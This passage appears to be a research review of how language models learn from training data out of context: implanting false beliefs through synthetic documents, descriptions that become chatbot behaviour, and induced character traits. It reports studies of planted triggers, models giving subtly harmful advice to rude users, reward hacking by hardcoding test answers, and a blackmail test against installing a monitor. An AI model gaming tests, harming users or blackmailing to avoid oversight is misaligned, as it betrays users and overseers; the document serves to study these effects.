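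The celebrity experiments raise the question of whether a model that has learned that City 50337 is Paris can also go from Paris to the code. Treutlein and colleagues tested the reverse direction by asking, for example, "Which of the following places is in France?" and listing the five codes. They also asked which of four coins to use to get heads, which of five names belonged to x + 5, and which of four variables had the value 1. According to their post, the models could select the right name.

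All these questions list the candidate codes in the prompt, so the model can work forwards from each code to its city and choose the one that matches. No test includes the question "Which numbered city is Paris?" without listing the codes, so the study does not show that a model could recall "City 50337" from "Paris".

The training data gives little reason to expect that the model could recall the code name. The code name was always in the question, and training adjusted the model only to predict the answers. Some answers repeated the code, as in "City 50337 is North of Kinshasa", but the model could copy it from the question and never had to recall it. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that models failed on reversed questions when training had never required them to predict the source.

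The Functions task included another kind of reversal. The models had to find an input that would produce a given output, although in training the input had always come first. They often succeeded, but the question again included the function's name. Once the name activates the idea of subtracting 1, finding the input is ordinary arithmetic. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the models relied on what they already knew about inverting functions. That knowledge would not help them reverse an arbitrary link between two invented names.

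### Why the prompt did worse

Treutlein and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning, with up to 200 of the training documents in its prompt. Its average score was lower than after fine-tuning in all five tasks, and in Locations, Coins and Parity Learning it did essentially no better than the baseline. Lampinen and colleagues, with their fictional celebrities, found that models did better with the training data in the prompt than after fine-tuning.

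In the celebrity experiment, one sentence in the prompt contains the answer, and the model only has to find and reverse it. In the city experiment, two hundred distances identify Paris almost beyond doubt, but none of them mentions it. The model has to combine them before it writes its first word, because Treutlein and colleagues did not let it reason in writing. Fine-tuning can spread this work over nearly 800 steps, each using 32 examples and changing the weights slightly. Evans similarly suggests that some of the reasoning in such cases may happen during training, as the model finds a way to compress the data.

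Fine-tuning also used more data, with 5,045 examples for each place. But the model's accuracy hardly changed between 10 and 200 examples in the prompt, so its inability to process the examples probably mattered more than the shortage of data. In Parity Learning, GPT-3.5 could not solve new sums even with 200 sums of the same kind in the prompt.

Treutlein and colleagues did not mean the comparison to show which method is better. They chose tasks that would demonstrate learning through fine-tuning, and did not try to improve the prompts. With city data in the prompt, GPT-4o, a stronger model from 2024, did better than GPT-3.5 but worse than the fine-tuned models. Current models that can write out their reasoning could presumably solve the three-distance example if given the distances in a prompt.

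Written reasoning may not remove the difficulty. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tested models that reason at length before answering. On one task, their accuracy fell sharply when the hidden structure in the prompt was a grid, even though they had learned the rule of the task. Most could describe hidden structures reasonably well, and the paper concludes that written reasoning may give models another way to use what they infer from a prompt.

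### Invented people and invented cities

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, found no comparable success with stated facts about invented people. In one task, for example, they fine-tuned a model on the facts that BlissfulHarbor was born in 2010 and that XenoGlimmer was born in the same year as BlissfulHarbor, then asked when XenoGlimmer was born. With 20 possible years, guessing is right 5% of the time. Llama 2 13B, a model from 2023, scored 5.0% after fine-tuning, and 6.0% when the two facts were next to each other in the training text. With both facts in the prompt, it scored 100%. On five similar tasks, it scored near chance after fine-tuning and between 84.7% and 100% with the facts in the prompt. Four other models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, also did poorly after fine-tuning.

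Examples of the required reasoning barely helped, raising accuracy on XenoGlimmer's type of question to 7.5%. Hu and colleagues then trained the model to write out the facts it needed before answering. It could then tell with 93.5% accuracy whether two people with known birth years were born in the same year. But when it had to recall who shared XenoGlimmer's birth year, it never named the right person. Hu and colleagues relate this failure to the reversal curse. It also matters that their training questions about shared birth years always named both people, so the model never had to recall one from the other.

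These results show that a model can fail to infer a fact even when the answer is familiar. The year 2010 is as familiar to a language model as Paris, yet Llama 2 could not infer that XenoGlimmer was born then. One difference is that identifying City 50337 as Paris makes thousands of training answers easier to predict, whereas inferring XenoGlimmer's birth year would help with very few, and the model could memorise those separately.

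A large amount of evidence is not always enough either. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on geometric questions about 5,075 real cities, identified only by code numbers. One model learned all seven kinds of question and formed an internal map from which a linear probe could read the cities' coordinates. Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic, collectively called Atlantis, and fine-tuned the model on 100,000 examples of a single task that included them. The fine-tuning data also contained some of the original data and a few examples of the other tasks.

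After training on distances, the model could use the new cities only in questions about distance. After training on angles, it could use them much better in all seven tasks. Park also tried every pair of tasks. Training on a pair that included distance often gave worse results than training on the better of the two tasks alone. When a probe trained on ordinary cities estimated the coordinates of Atlantis, its errors were nearly ten times as large for models whose fine-tuning had included distances. A model that had seen Atlantis from the beginning of training placed it as accurately as other cities.

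So distances can determine a location mathematically without leading a model to place it on its internal map. GPT-3.5 already had Paris on its map and only needed to connect a code to it, while Park's model had to create new places. This supports the view that an existing concept matters, but Park's models were also far smaller, and about half of the examples for City 50337 were compass directions. Park does not know why distance behaves differently from the other tasks.

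### A word to say or a place to reason about

Three features could explain why the fact about City 50337 transferred when so many stated facts did not: the answer was already familiar, the training examples were varied, and the code name came before the answer in both training and testing. This order explains why the reversal curse does not appear in the main results, since none of the ordinary tests requires the model to recall the code name. The order can't explain the success on questions about countries and foods, because the two-step questions about stated facts used the same order as their training and still often failed.

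Familiarity is a better-supported explanation. A single vector supplied much of what Gemma needed, and GPT-3.5 chose the more famous Istanbul over Ankara, the correct answer. Daphne Barrington, by contrast, had no existing representation for a vector to activate. But New Zealand was also familiar to the models that learned Iwakura Tomomi's new citizenship, and they could seldom use that fact to name the prime minister.

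The kind of variety in the training examples probably matters. The celebrity facts also came in many wordings, but every wording of a fact led to the same name or description. A model can learn such examples by making a few words more probable after a given prompt. Shi's experiments suggest that ordinary fine-tuning stores a new citizenship in much this way, as a word to output. The examples about City 50337 have hundreds of different answers, none of which is "Paris". To predict them all from one piece of knowledge, the model has to use the code in geographical calculations as it would use the name "Paris". It can then use the same representation to name a country or a dish.

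This explanation combines results from different models and has not been tested. Treutlein and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the plain statement "City 50337 is Paris". If the explanation is right, such a model should name Paris more than 56% of the time, the rate in their experiment, but do worse than the distance-trained models when asked to choose a food.

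## Cakes baked at 450 degrees: false facts taught through varied documents

Unlike the City 50337 experiment, a later study compared varied evidence with a repeated statement, though for another kind of fact. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught models false claims, such as that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (232°C) instead of the usual 350°F (177°C). They mainly used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on many machine-written documents that all assume the claim is true.

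Safety researchers use this method to study models in situations that are hard to stage. For example, a model that wrongly believes nobody is testing it may show how it would behave in ordinary use. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026) reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, uses the method often.

### From one claim to 40,000 documents

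The procedure builds on one that Rowan Wang, Avery Griffin and colleagues published on Anthropic's research blog in April 2025. It starts with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim holds. The description includes background, supporting reasons and consequences, and it settles questions that the bare claim leaves open. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, for instance, would a year still last as long? The remaining steps are:

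1. A language model lists types of document, such as academic papers, news articles and textbooks.
2. It proposes specific documents of each type and writes them in full.
3. It criticises and revises each document.
4. The researchers put the same short tag in front of every document and add an equal number of ordinary web texts.
5. They fine-tune a chat model on the whole collection with LoRA.

The tag is "masked", which means that training never requires the model to predict it.

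In the main experiments, Slocum and colleagues taught Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 Meta model, one claim at a time. For each claim, they used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each and 40,000 web texts. Writing the documents cost about $80 per claim.

The researchers compared training on varied documents with two other methods. For prompting, a Claude model wrote 20 system prompts that argued for the claim, and the researchers kept the most effective one. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes the weights of a single layer so that the model links a subject to a new object, such as 450°F instead of 350°F. AlphaEdit works on single sentences, so they had to break each description into many short claims, which put the method at a disadvantage.

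### Three tests of belief depth

Slocum and colleagues use "belief depth" to mean how closely an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from pre-training. They measured it through generality (whether the model uses the claim in related tasks), robustness (whether it keeps to the claim when challenged) and internal representation (whether its activations for the claim resemble those for true statements). For generality and robustness, another language model judged whether each answer matched the false version of the fact or the true one, and the researchers left out unclear answers.

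The generality tests measured whether the model used the claim when it wasn't asked about it directly. For example, the model had to write code for a smart oven or answer a question about safety rules in commercial bakeries. It also had to roughly estimate quantities that depend on the claim only indirectly. Slocum and colleagues give the example of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long its ovens last and therefore on how hot they run. Prompting and synthetic documents both did well on these tests, except with the least plausible claims, while direct editing mostly failed. The model also gave answers consistent with the claim as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English, although all the documents were in English.

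Models fine-tuned on synthetic documents were much less likely to give up a false claim when challenged than models given the claim in a prompt. In one test, the researchers told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. This hardly affected the fine-tuned models, but the prompted ones often gave up the claim. In another test, a second language model argued against the claim over four turns. One claim was that Kansas voters removed abortion protections from their state constitution in 2022, when they actually voted to keep them. The fine-tuned model defended this claim by citing high rural turnout, a detail from the invented description. The prompted model eventually conceded that its account had problems.

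Longer reasoning did not help models reject the claims either. Slocum and colleagues had Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, use up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning to look for contradictions. It reversed its position during that reasoning in at most 10% of cases. They suggest that reasoning training gives models little incentive to question what they already treat as true.

The 24 claims fell into four classes of plausibility, with nine egregious claims and five in each of the other classes. The table summarises the results for synthetic documents. The last column comes from a separate experiment with a smaller model, described below.

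| Class | Example | Used in related tasks | Kept when challenged | Undetected by the stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Usually | Usually | All |
| Earlier event | Kansas removed its abortion protections in 2022 | Usually | Usually | 3 of 5 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Usually | Usually | None |
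| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Less often | Often not | None |

The result in the first row is less impressive than it looks because the true events in this class were often surprising, so even the original model tended to favour the false versions. The cake claim is in the egregious class, which shows that even some very implausible claims can affect the oven code and maintenance budgets a model writes.

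The fine-tuned model used the inverse-cube law of gravity to solve physics problems, but when asked to criticise a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. Fine-tuning had evidently added the new law without removing the old one, and which one the model used depended on the task. A model in the capitals experiment could also produce a fact for one kind of request and not for another, but it had no competing answer from pre-training.

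For the third test, Slocum and colleagues trained linear probes on statements about ordinary facts to tell true from false using the model's activations. The probes classed most of the implanted claims as true and the correct versions as false. The probes also did this for claims given only in a prompt, which the model readily abandoned when challenged, so this result is weak evidence of how firmly a model holds a claim.

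The stricter version used Llama 3.1 8B, which learned 20 false and 20 true claims from synthetic documents. The researchers trained probes on these claims and 20 ordinary facts, leaving out one topic each time for testing. The probes missed all the false claims about events after the training data ends and three of the five about earlier events, but detected the other false claims. The probes seem to rely partly on how normal or surprising a statement is, and the synthetic documents contain far more words for surprise than web text does, so detection does not prove that the model "knows" a claim is false.

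### Varied documents and believable ones

To test the effect of variety, Slocum and colleagues kept the number of texts at 40,000 and changed how many different instructions they used to generate them. At one extreme, every text was a paraphrase of the original description. Models trained on paraphrases did about as well as models trained on varied documents when asked about the claim directly, but much worse when the claim was only indirectly relevant. They could state a claim more easily than they could use it, like the models that could state Iwakura Tomomi's new citizenship but not name his prime minister.

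This is good causal evidence for variety, because the claim and the number of texts stayed the same, but it does not show how variety works. A document about oven design may already include the consequences of a 450°F temperature for an oven, in which case the language model that wrote the document has already produced some of the inferences. Lampinen and colleagues deliberately added such inferences to their training set. Varied documents may therefore teach more of the claim's consequences as well as connect the claim to more of what the fine-tuned model has already learned.

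The researchers started with documents that had obvious flaws, such as unfilled "[Name Here]" placeholders, and had a Claude model improve one feature at a time. Making the documents state the claim more directly or agree better with the description helped a great deal, but making them more realistic helped little. Naming famous institutions worked no better than naming invented ones or none at all. Llama rated many of the documents as obviously synthetic when asked, yet still learned from them.

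Starting every document with a warning that its content was false reduced the models' belief only in the egregious claims. One version of the warning called the document a fake from "Makebelievistan". The models could recognise such warnings when asked about them, but training still implanted the more plausible claims.

The probability that the original model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions mattered more, explaining about 60% of the variation in success on most measures. Claims generally took hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and additional documents helped the egregious ones most. One egregious claim was that programmers commonly mark code with an "ignore below" comment and reviewers then skip that code. When the researchers replaced its 40,000 documents with 2,000, repeated to keep the amount of training the same, agreement with the claim in open questions fell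 from 80% to 50%.

### Claims that turn up uninvited

Facts taught this way can appear in answers to questions that aren't about them. One model was taught the false claim that an advisory committee had unanimously backed Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, after strong trial results. When it was asked how the US drug regulator generally assesses treatments for rare neurological diseases, its answer included Relyvrio and the invented results. It also mentioned treatments like Relyvrio in advice on choosing a career in healthcare policy.

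These examples come from tests of how often a model mentions a claim when the original model would not. Training on the synthetic documents alone raised this rate considerably. Adding web text lowered it, and also adding the masked tag lowered it further, but the models still mentioned their claims somewhat more often than the original model.

The mix of documents in the training set explains why the tag helps. If the set contains only documents about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by expecting every text to be about cakes. Adding an equal amount of web text reduces the share of cake documents to 50%. When the cake documents begin with a tag, their share is 100% among texts with the tag and close to zero among the rest, so expecting cakes is useful only after the tag. Users never type the tag, and the model mostly leaves cakes out of unrelated conversations.

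The tag has little effect on whether the model uses the claim when a question calls for it. So the habit of raising the subject depends largely on its training cue, while use of the fact does not. We would expect the opposite if facts were always more tied to their training context than dispositions.

Leakage could also inflate the generality scores, since a model that mentions 450°F at every opportunity will mention it in a maintenance estimate too. Leakage probably explains only a small part of the scores, because the main results come from models trained with both precautions. Slocum and colleagues found that these precautions did not greatly weaken the models' belief in the claims.

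The implanted claim can also leave a trace in a model's activations when the model reads unrelated text. Slocum and colleagues ran 2,000 ordinary web texts through a small Qwen model before and after training it without these precautions. When they translated the average difference in activations into words, many of the words concerned the claim. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) treats such traces as a general effect of training on a narrow range of texts.

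The claims themselves did stay tied to one cue. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations whose system prompt called the claims false and told the model to pretend they were true. When they removed this prompt for the test, the model no longer asserted the claims. The same instruction worked only partly when placed at the top of documents. They suggest that, with the instruction, training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. If so, a fact stays tied to its cue when the cue gives the model another reason to produce the training text.

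### One model for any claim

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tie facts to a cue on purpose. Synthetic document fine-tuning needs a new training run for every claim or set of claims, and they wanted a single model that would treat any claim placed in a special tag as something it already knew. Each training example gives a claim f inside the tag, followed by a document that assumes f is true. As before, the loss covers only the document, whose tokens are d₁ to d_n:

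loss = −log p(d₁ | f) − log p(d₂ | f, d₁) − … − log p(d_n | f, d₁, …, d_n−1)

In the earlier method, the tag is uninformative, so the model has to store the claim in its weights. Here the claim is already in the prompt, so the model can predict the document by learning a general rule of writing as though the tag's content were true. Such a rule is closer to a disposition than to a fact.

They trained their main model, based on Qwen3-8B, on nearly 500,000 documents about 1,025 claims. Some documents had true claims in the tag, so that the tag would not become a sign of falsehood. The training set also included ordinary conversations in which the tag was missing, empty or irrelevant to the question.

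Sutradhar and Roger tested the model on claims that were not in its training set. An answer counted as belief only if it followed the claim and never mentioned the tag or the prompt as its source, even in the model's written reasoning. On simple questions, the original model met this standard 9% of the time, and a model trained on 10,000 claims did so 86% of the time. Adding documents about the same claims helped less. With 40 training claims, the rate was 21% with one document per claim, 28% with 100, and 32% with 500. The model apparently needs to train on a variety of claims to learn a general rule about the tag, just as it needs a variety of documents about one claim to use that claim widely.

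When asked about a claim's consequences or for rough estimates, the model did nearly as well as models fine-tuned on each claim separately, except on events after its training data ends. In practical tasks, such as debugging code, it often cited the prompt as its source. To discourage this, the researchers added reinforcement learning that rewarded answers that used the claim without naming the source.

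Under pressure, these models held to the claims more often than the original model but less often than models trained on a single claim. In one test, a user rejected the claim twice, the second time citing authoritative references. The original model still asserted the claim afterwards in 0.6% of conversations, compared with 47% for the model trained on tagged documents and 55% after reinforcement learning. The 55% figure is hard to interpret because a reward for not mentioning the tag may have taught the model to hide its source without changing how it treats the claim. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, followed new claims about 90% of the time, but in at most 20% of cases did it follow them without citing the prompt.

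Putting a tag at the start of every document was not enough to keep the false claims from appearing without it. The model also had to see how to answer when the tag was absent. After training on tagged documents alone, it still showed the false beliefs in 56% of tests without the tag, and in up to 77% at higher learning rates. Sutradhar and Roger therefore added the ordinary conversations. With these and a low learning rate, belief without the tag stayed at the original model's level.

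### Belief, role-play and side effects

A model that accepts whatever its tag contains may only be role-playing the belief. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that current measures can't distinguish role-playing from actual belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the same doubt about synthetic document fine-tuning, and adds that an implanted belief may appear in some contexts but not others, as the gravity claim did.

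One partial remedy is to use harmful claims, which a model may refuse to role-play. Slocum and colleagues tried something similar by creating situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm. When the false claims were subtle or about earlier events, the fine-tuned models kept to them much more often than a model told to pretend, so simple pretence is unlikely to explain their answers in those cases.

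Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs of disbelief inside their models. They used a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into words, and counted terms such as "false" and "mistaken" among the ten most prominent words. At the end of the tag, the original model averaged 0.53 such words for false claims and 0.01 for true ones. The model trained on tagged documents averaged 0.01 for both.

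For a separate set of false statements placed in the system prompt without a tag, the count fell from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained ones, so training had also weakened the signal outside the tag. The low counts are consistent with belief, but also with a learned habit of not checking statements in the prompt.

Teaching a model a single false fact can also make it more credulous in general. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real, including invented ones such as a mineral called orrenite. The original model gave the invented things an average probability of 0.8% of being real. In 25 models, each fine-tuned on documents about one false claim, the average rose to 34%, compared with 12% in the model trained with the tag. Confidence in real things hardly changed. The researchers don't mention adding web text to the single-claim training,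 and the precautions that reduce uninvited mentions might reduce this effect too.

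## Pangolin answers in German: descriptions that become behaviour

The sentence "Pangolin answers in German" contains no German and no example conversation. A model that has learned this sentence must turn the description into behaviour to reply in German as Pangolin.

In *Taken out of context* (2023), Berglund and colleagues tested this step with seven invented chatbots. They fine-tuned GPT-3 and Llama-1 models on descriptions of the chatbots, with no examples of their replies. The test prompt gave a chatbot's name and a user's input, and the model had to write the chatbot's reply without first writing out any reasoning.

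### Seven chatbots

The largest GPT-3 replied correctly in at most 6% of cases after fine-tuning on one sentence per chatbot, repeated in 300 documents. The original model scored 2%, and the researchers attribute the difference to noise in the scoring. When they replaced the copies with 300 different wordings, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", accuracy rose to 17%.

It rose to about 37% when the training set also covered three other chatbots, each with descriptions and 50 examples of its replies. The model could learn from these that a chatbot's description predicts its replies. The examples did not help without the paraphrases. Paraphrases had not helped with the reversed celebrity facts, but that task required the model to recall a name, which the prompt supplied here.

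The average hides large differences between the seven tasks:

| Chatbot | Described behaviour | Correct replies, largest GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Quokka | Always says "I am helpful, harmless, and honest" | 100% |
| Raccoon | Gives the opposite of an adjective | 70% |
| Aardvark | Gives a country's calling code | 60% |
| Narwhal | Says whether a text is positive or negative | 10% |
| Kakapo | Picks out the name in a text | 10% |
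| Pangolin | Answers in German | 0% |
| Albatross | Answers incorrectly | 0% |

Quokka's task is close to reciting a memorised phrase, and the average for the other six is only 25%. Average accuracy also depended on the prompt format, ranging from 5% to 42% across seven formats.

Accuracy rose with model size, from 10% for the smallest GPT-3 to 37% for the largest. Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions in response to new prompts, but they could not act on what they recalled. Some of the improvement with size comes from larger models also being better at these tasks when the instruction is in the prompt.

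In a harder version, the prompt identified the chatbot only indirectly, for example as the assistant made by a company called Latent. Separate documents stated that Latent had released Pangolin. The best model, a Llama-1 with 13 billion parameters, scored 9%. Scores on most tasks were near zero, but in one prompt format GPT-3 models answered in German most of the time. The prompt mentioned neither Pangolin nor German, so this is hard to explain unless the models had combined the fact that Latent released Pangolin with the fact that Pangolin answers in German.

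### What a description does to later training

A description can matter even when the model rarely acts on it. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned one Llama-1 model with 7 billion parameters on the full set of descriptions, and another on the same set without those of Pangolin. They then trained both by reinforcement learning to write film reviews as Pangolin, with the reward

R = positivity of the review (0 to 1) + 10 if the review is in German

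Nothing in the prompt or the task suggested German. The model trained without descriptions of Pangolin wrote increasingly positive reviews and levelled off at a reward of about 0.95. The model trained with them wrote in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps and reached a reward of 9.16. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only replies that a model sometimes produces, and the descriptions apparently made German reviews likely enough for training to reinforce them.

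*Out-of-Context Abduction* reports a similar effect in GPT-4o. The researchers fine-tuned it on 300 questions and answers about each of three chatbots, including Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. They then trained it in seven rounds on replies in which more and more words began with vowels. After four rounds, half the model's own words did. A copy that had not learned about Axolotl took all seven rounds to reach that level. In the smaller GPT-4o mini, the descriptions made no significant difference.

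The same study tested whether the model could infer a chatbot's name from its behaviour. The researchers showed the model a conversation in which the assistant had replied in German, then asked the model its name. It answered "Pangolin" at least 84% of the time, compared with 49% without a conversation. The success is real but limited, because the model was already inclined to call itself Pangolin. It could not identify Axolotl or the yes-or-no chatbot Albatross from their replies, and GPT-4o mini identified none of the three.

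The name the model gave itself and its behaviour also diverged during the seven rounds of vowel training. The model called itself Axolotl more often at first, but from the sixth round on it did so less often than before the training began, even though its replies resembled Axolotl's more than ever. The researchers suggest that the model may simply have been forgetting the earlier documents.

### Running a program known only from its code

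Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) studied more exact descriptions in *Programming by Backprop*. They trained models on the Python code of invented functions with names such as "Zibble", then asked for a function's output on a given number without showing the code. To succeed, a model has to carry out several steps of arithmetic that it knows only from its training data.

They distinguish two losses. For a function with code s, and a prompt c that names the function,

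loss on the code = −log p(s | c)

loss on an example = −log p(y | c, x)

where x is an input and y the worked solution. The first loss rewards a model for reproducing the code, but not for running it. Training on the code of new functions alone accordingly gave little or no success.

Training in two stages worked. Qwen3-14B, an open model from 2025, first learned 100 functions from both their code and 30 examples each. The second stage gave it only the code of 100 other functions. On these it gave the right output 37% of the time, compared with zero before training. The first stage serves as practice, like the one in the capitals experiment by Jang and colleagues and the three extra chatbots in *Taken out of context*.

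After the first stage, training on a function's code once per pass through the data taught the model about as much as 100 worked examples of that function. This comparison doesn't count the first stage of training, which the model needs before it can learn this much from code. Varied wordings of the prompt were again essential, and code worked better than an equivalent description in English. The models were more reliable with the code in the prompt than after any of this training.

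The method also worked for grammar. Cook and colleagues invented 200 small grammars, which differed in features such as whether the verb came before the object. After learning to write sentences in half of them, models could follow the others from their rules alone far more often than chance, without writing out their reasoning. So models can learn from a description how to write sentences, as well as how to calculate answers.

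### Taking on the rest of a character

In all these tests except the abduction ones, the prompt named or otherwise referred to the chatbot or function. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, used a behaviour as the cue instead of a name. Their documents described invented characters with two traits each. Ducky, for instance, explains science in the voice of a rubber duck and urges people to give up their human friends. Quanquer is fascinated by quantum physics and wants to conquer humanity, and Acaciawl loves owls and acacia trees.

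For each character, the researchers fine-tuned models on 1,000 documents mixed with an equal amount of web text. The documents had almost no visible effect. For example, when users described trouble with a friend, the model never told them to abandon the friendship. The researchers then trained it on 1,000 ordinary science questions answered in the voice of a rubber duck, with no mention of friendship. After this training, it began telling users to let their friends go.

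The same thing happened with all three characters in both models tested, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B. The second, untrained habit appeared in 23% to 93% of replies to relevant questions. Without the documents, the same training on the first habit never produced the second. Training on a merely similar habit was not enough either. In Qwen, training on a taste for chemistry or artificial intelligence instead of quantum physics produced the wish to conquer humanity in at most 10% of replies, and results for the other two characters were similar.

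Training the model on a description of Ducky is not enough to make it behave as described. Training it to talk like a rubber duck as well can lead it to apply the description to itself. A system prompt can do the same without further training. When Hahm and colleagues instructed Qwen to be a cheerful rubber duck, it discouraged friendships in 45% of replies.

The model could also chain habits together. The researchers added documents that linked discouraging friendships to recommending whisky as a present for classmates, without mentioning rubber ducks. After training on the duck's voice alone, the model recommended whisky in 64% of replies. For the other two characters, the rates were 71% and 100%. By contrast, the invented facts in Balesni and colleagues' study did not combine when they came from separate documents. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, and Hahm and colleagues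 do not establish the mechanism. The chatbot may not need an exact intermediate answer, because a general shift towards one character may be enough to make a related one more likely.

The links in these documents were much more explicit than those in ordinary text. The instructions for writing about Acaciawl specified that anyone who prefers an animal other than the owl also prefers a tree other than the acacia. Even so, one link worked in only one direction. Training Qwen to discourage friendships never made it talk like a rubber duck, perhaps because the 1,000 training replies were all in a plain style, which taught it not to talk that way. For the other two characters, training on the second habit produced the first in at least 97% of replies.

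### Habits from stories about people

The assistant can also pick up habits from characters who are not chatbots and are not named in the conversation. For *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.6 to write short stories in which one person helps another, then tested the models as ordinary assistants.

In one set of 6,000 stories, 100 contained a helper who gives good advice until the other person becomes insulting, then gives subtly harmful advice. After training on these stories, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user became rude, and in none where the user stayed polite. When it was trained only on harmless stories, the rate for rude users was 0.9%.

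These stories show the habit in dialogue, so they are closer to examples than to descriptions. Another experiment used stories without such examples. The helpers always gave good advice about spreadsheets, but the narration hinted through their posture and gestures that they disliked the work. After training on these stories, Kimi chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional one 16% of the time, compared with 66% when the narration hinted at pleasure and 43% when it was neutral. No character had stated a preference or made such a choice. Kimi also chose logic puzzles more often after training on the stories about people who enjoyed spreadsheets.

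The assistant copies some characters more than others. The researchers gave two types of character different quirks with the same trigger. For example, when someone tells them not to do something, helpful characters might start talking about bees and dismissive ones about crows. The researchers also swapped the quirks, in case one was easier to learn. The trained assistant showed the helpful characters' quirk about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' about 10%. A system prompt that made the assistant dismissive reversed this preference, so the model had learned both quirks and tied each to a type of character.

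Helpful and dismissive characters differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell which differences affect the assistant. A further experiment varied only the university named on objects in the stories, such as a mug, and the researchers filled in the name last. GPT-4.1 showed the quirk of helpers from elite universities, such as Stanford, in 49.6% of conversations, and the quirk of helpers from less selective ones, such as the University of Northern Iowa, in 21.7%. Apparently the model represents its assistant as more like a Stanford graduate, although nobody is known to have trained it to present itself as one.

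According to *Story Imprinting*, training on the stories ties the quirk to the model's internal state just before it. In a chat, the model then shows the quirk more often the more closely its state resembles the one in the stories. This differs somewhat from the view of Marks and colleagues that fine-tuning selects a character the model already knows. Pre-training text is unlikely to contain a type of person who talks about bees whenever someone says "don't", so the model seems able to attach a new habit to a familiar kind of character.

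How much this matters for commercial training is uncertain. Simple triggered habits survived when the researchers mixed ordinary chat data into the training set. But in a model without assistant training, mixing the stories with text like that used in pre-training greatly weakened the preference for similar characters.

### Approving of cheating

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to use descriptions to stop a disposition from developing. Models that learn to earn reward through loopholes, known as reward hacking, can start to behave badly in unrelated situations, which is one form of emergent misalignment. Inoculation prompting, in which a system prompt during training calls the cheating acceptable, can prevent this spread. Jose and Stastny asked whether giving a model documents beforehand could provide the same protection.

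They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents, made in much the same way as the cake documents. These described reward hacking as a valuable way for developers to find and fix flaws in their tests. Afterwards, the model spoke well of reward hacking when asked directly and in related tasks, and it continued to do so in debates. It also judged examples of its own cheating more favourably than the original model did.

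The researchers then used reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by writing in the expected answers or by ending the program before the tests ran. In runs where the model discovered these tricks, it ended up using them nearly all the time, with or without the documents.

Jose and Stastny measured misalignment by averaging ten scores for behaviours such as deceiving users or framing a colleague for a violation. The runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and those without them between 0.25 and 0.36. So the model that approved of reward hacking became more misaligned by learning it. In the same set-up without the documents, an inoculation prompt kept the scores close to those of models that never learned to cheat.

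Some of this gap already existed before the reinforcement learning. One of the ten tests gives the model an opportunity to use blackmail to prevent the installation of a monitoring system. The documents alone raised the score on this test from about 0 to about 0.9, for reasons the researchers do not fully understand. Without it, the averages are:

| Model | Before learning to cheat | After | Increase |
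|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
| Llama with the documents | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

The increase is about four times as large with the documents, so the blackmail test does not explain the result. There were only four runs with the documents and five without, but the two groups differ significantly on this measure.

### Adding a link and overriding one

A second experiment by Jose and Stastny shows that documents of this kind can steer later training. They wrote about 19,000 documents claiming that models that reward hack also tend towards consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make an action right or wrong. After training on these documents and the same reinforcement learning, Llama gave consequentialist reasons for its moral choices much more often. Neither the documents nor the reinforcement learning had much effect alone. Hahm and colleagues found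 the same pattern with Ducky.

Jose and Stastny attribute the difference between their two results to what the model had already learned. The original Llama had no noticeable link between cheating on tests and consequentialism, so the documents could add one. But pre-training had presumably already linked cheating with bad character, and the documents were meant to override that link. They contained about 200 million tokens, compared with hundreds of billions or trillions in pre-training. Frequent mentions of reward hacking may even strengthen the old link, which would explain why the model ended up worse than it did without the documents.

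The distinction is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. It comes from comparing two sets of documents that differ in subject, size and intended effect, on one model and one set of problems. The documents praising reward hacking also created a new link between cheating and helpfulness. The published sample praises systems that find loopholes and report them, whereas the trained model used its loopholes without being asked to report anything. Jose and Stastny acknowledge that more specific documents might have worked better. A cleaner test would use documents of the same kind and number to change several links that differ only in how strong they are in the original model.

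Overriding also has to mean more than contradicting what the model normally does. Giving harmful advice contradicts an assistant's training, yet 100 stories were enough to make the assistant do it when insulted. Those stories added a habit for one new situation and did not change how the assistant treated polite users. The documents about reward hacking, by contrast, had to prevent something that reinforcement learning would otherwise cause.

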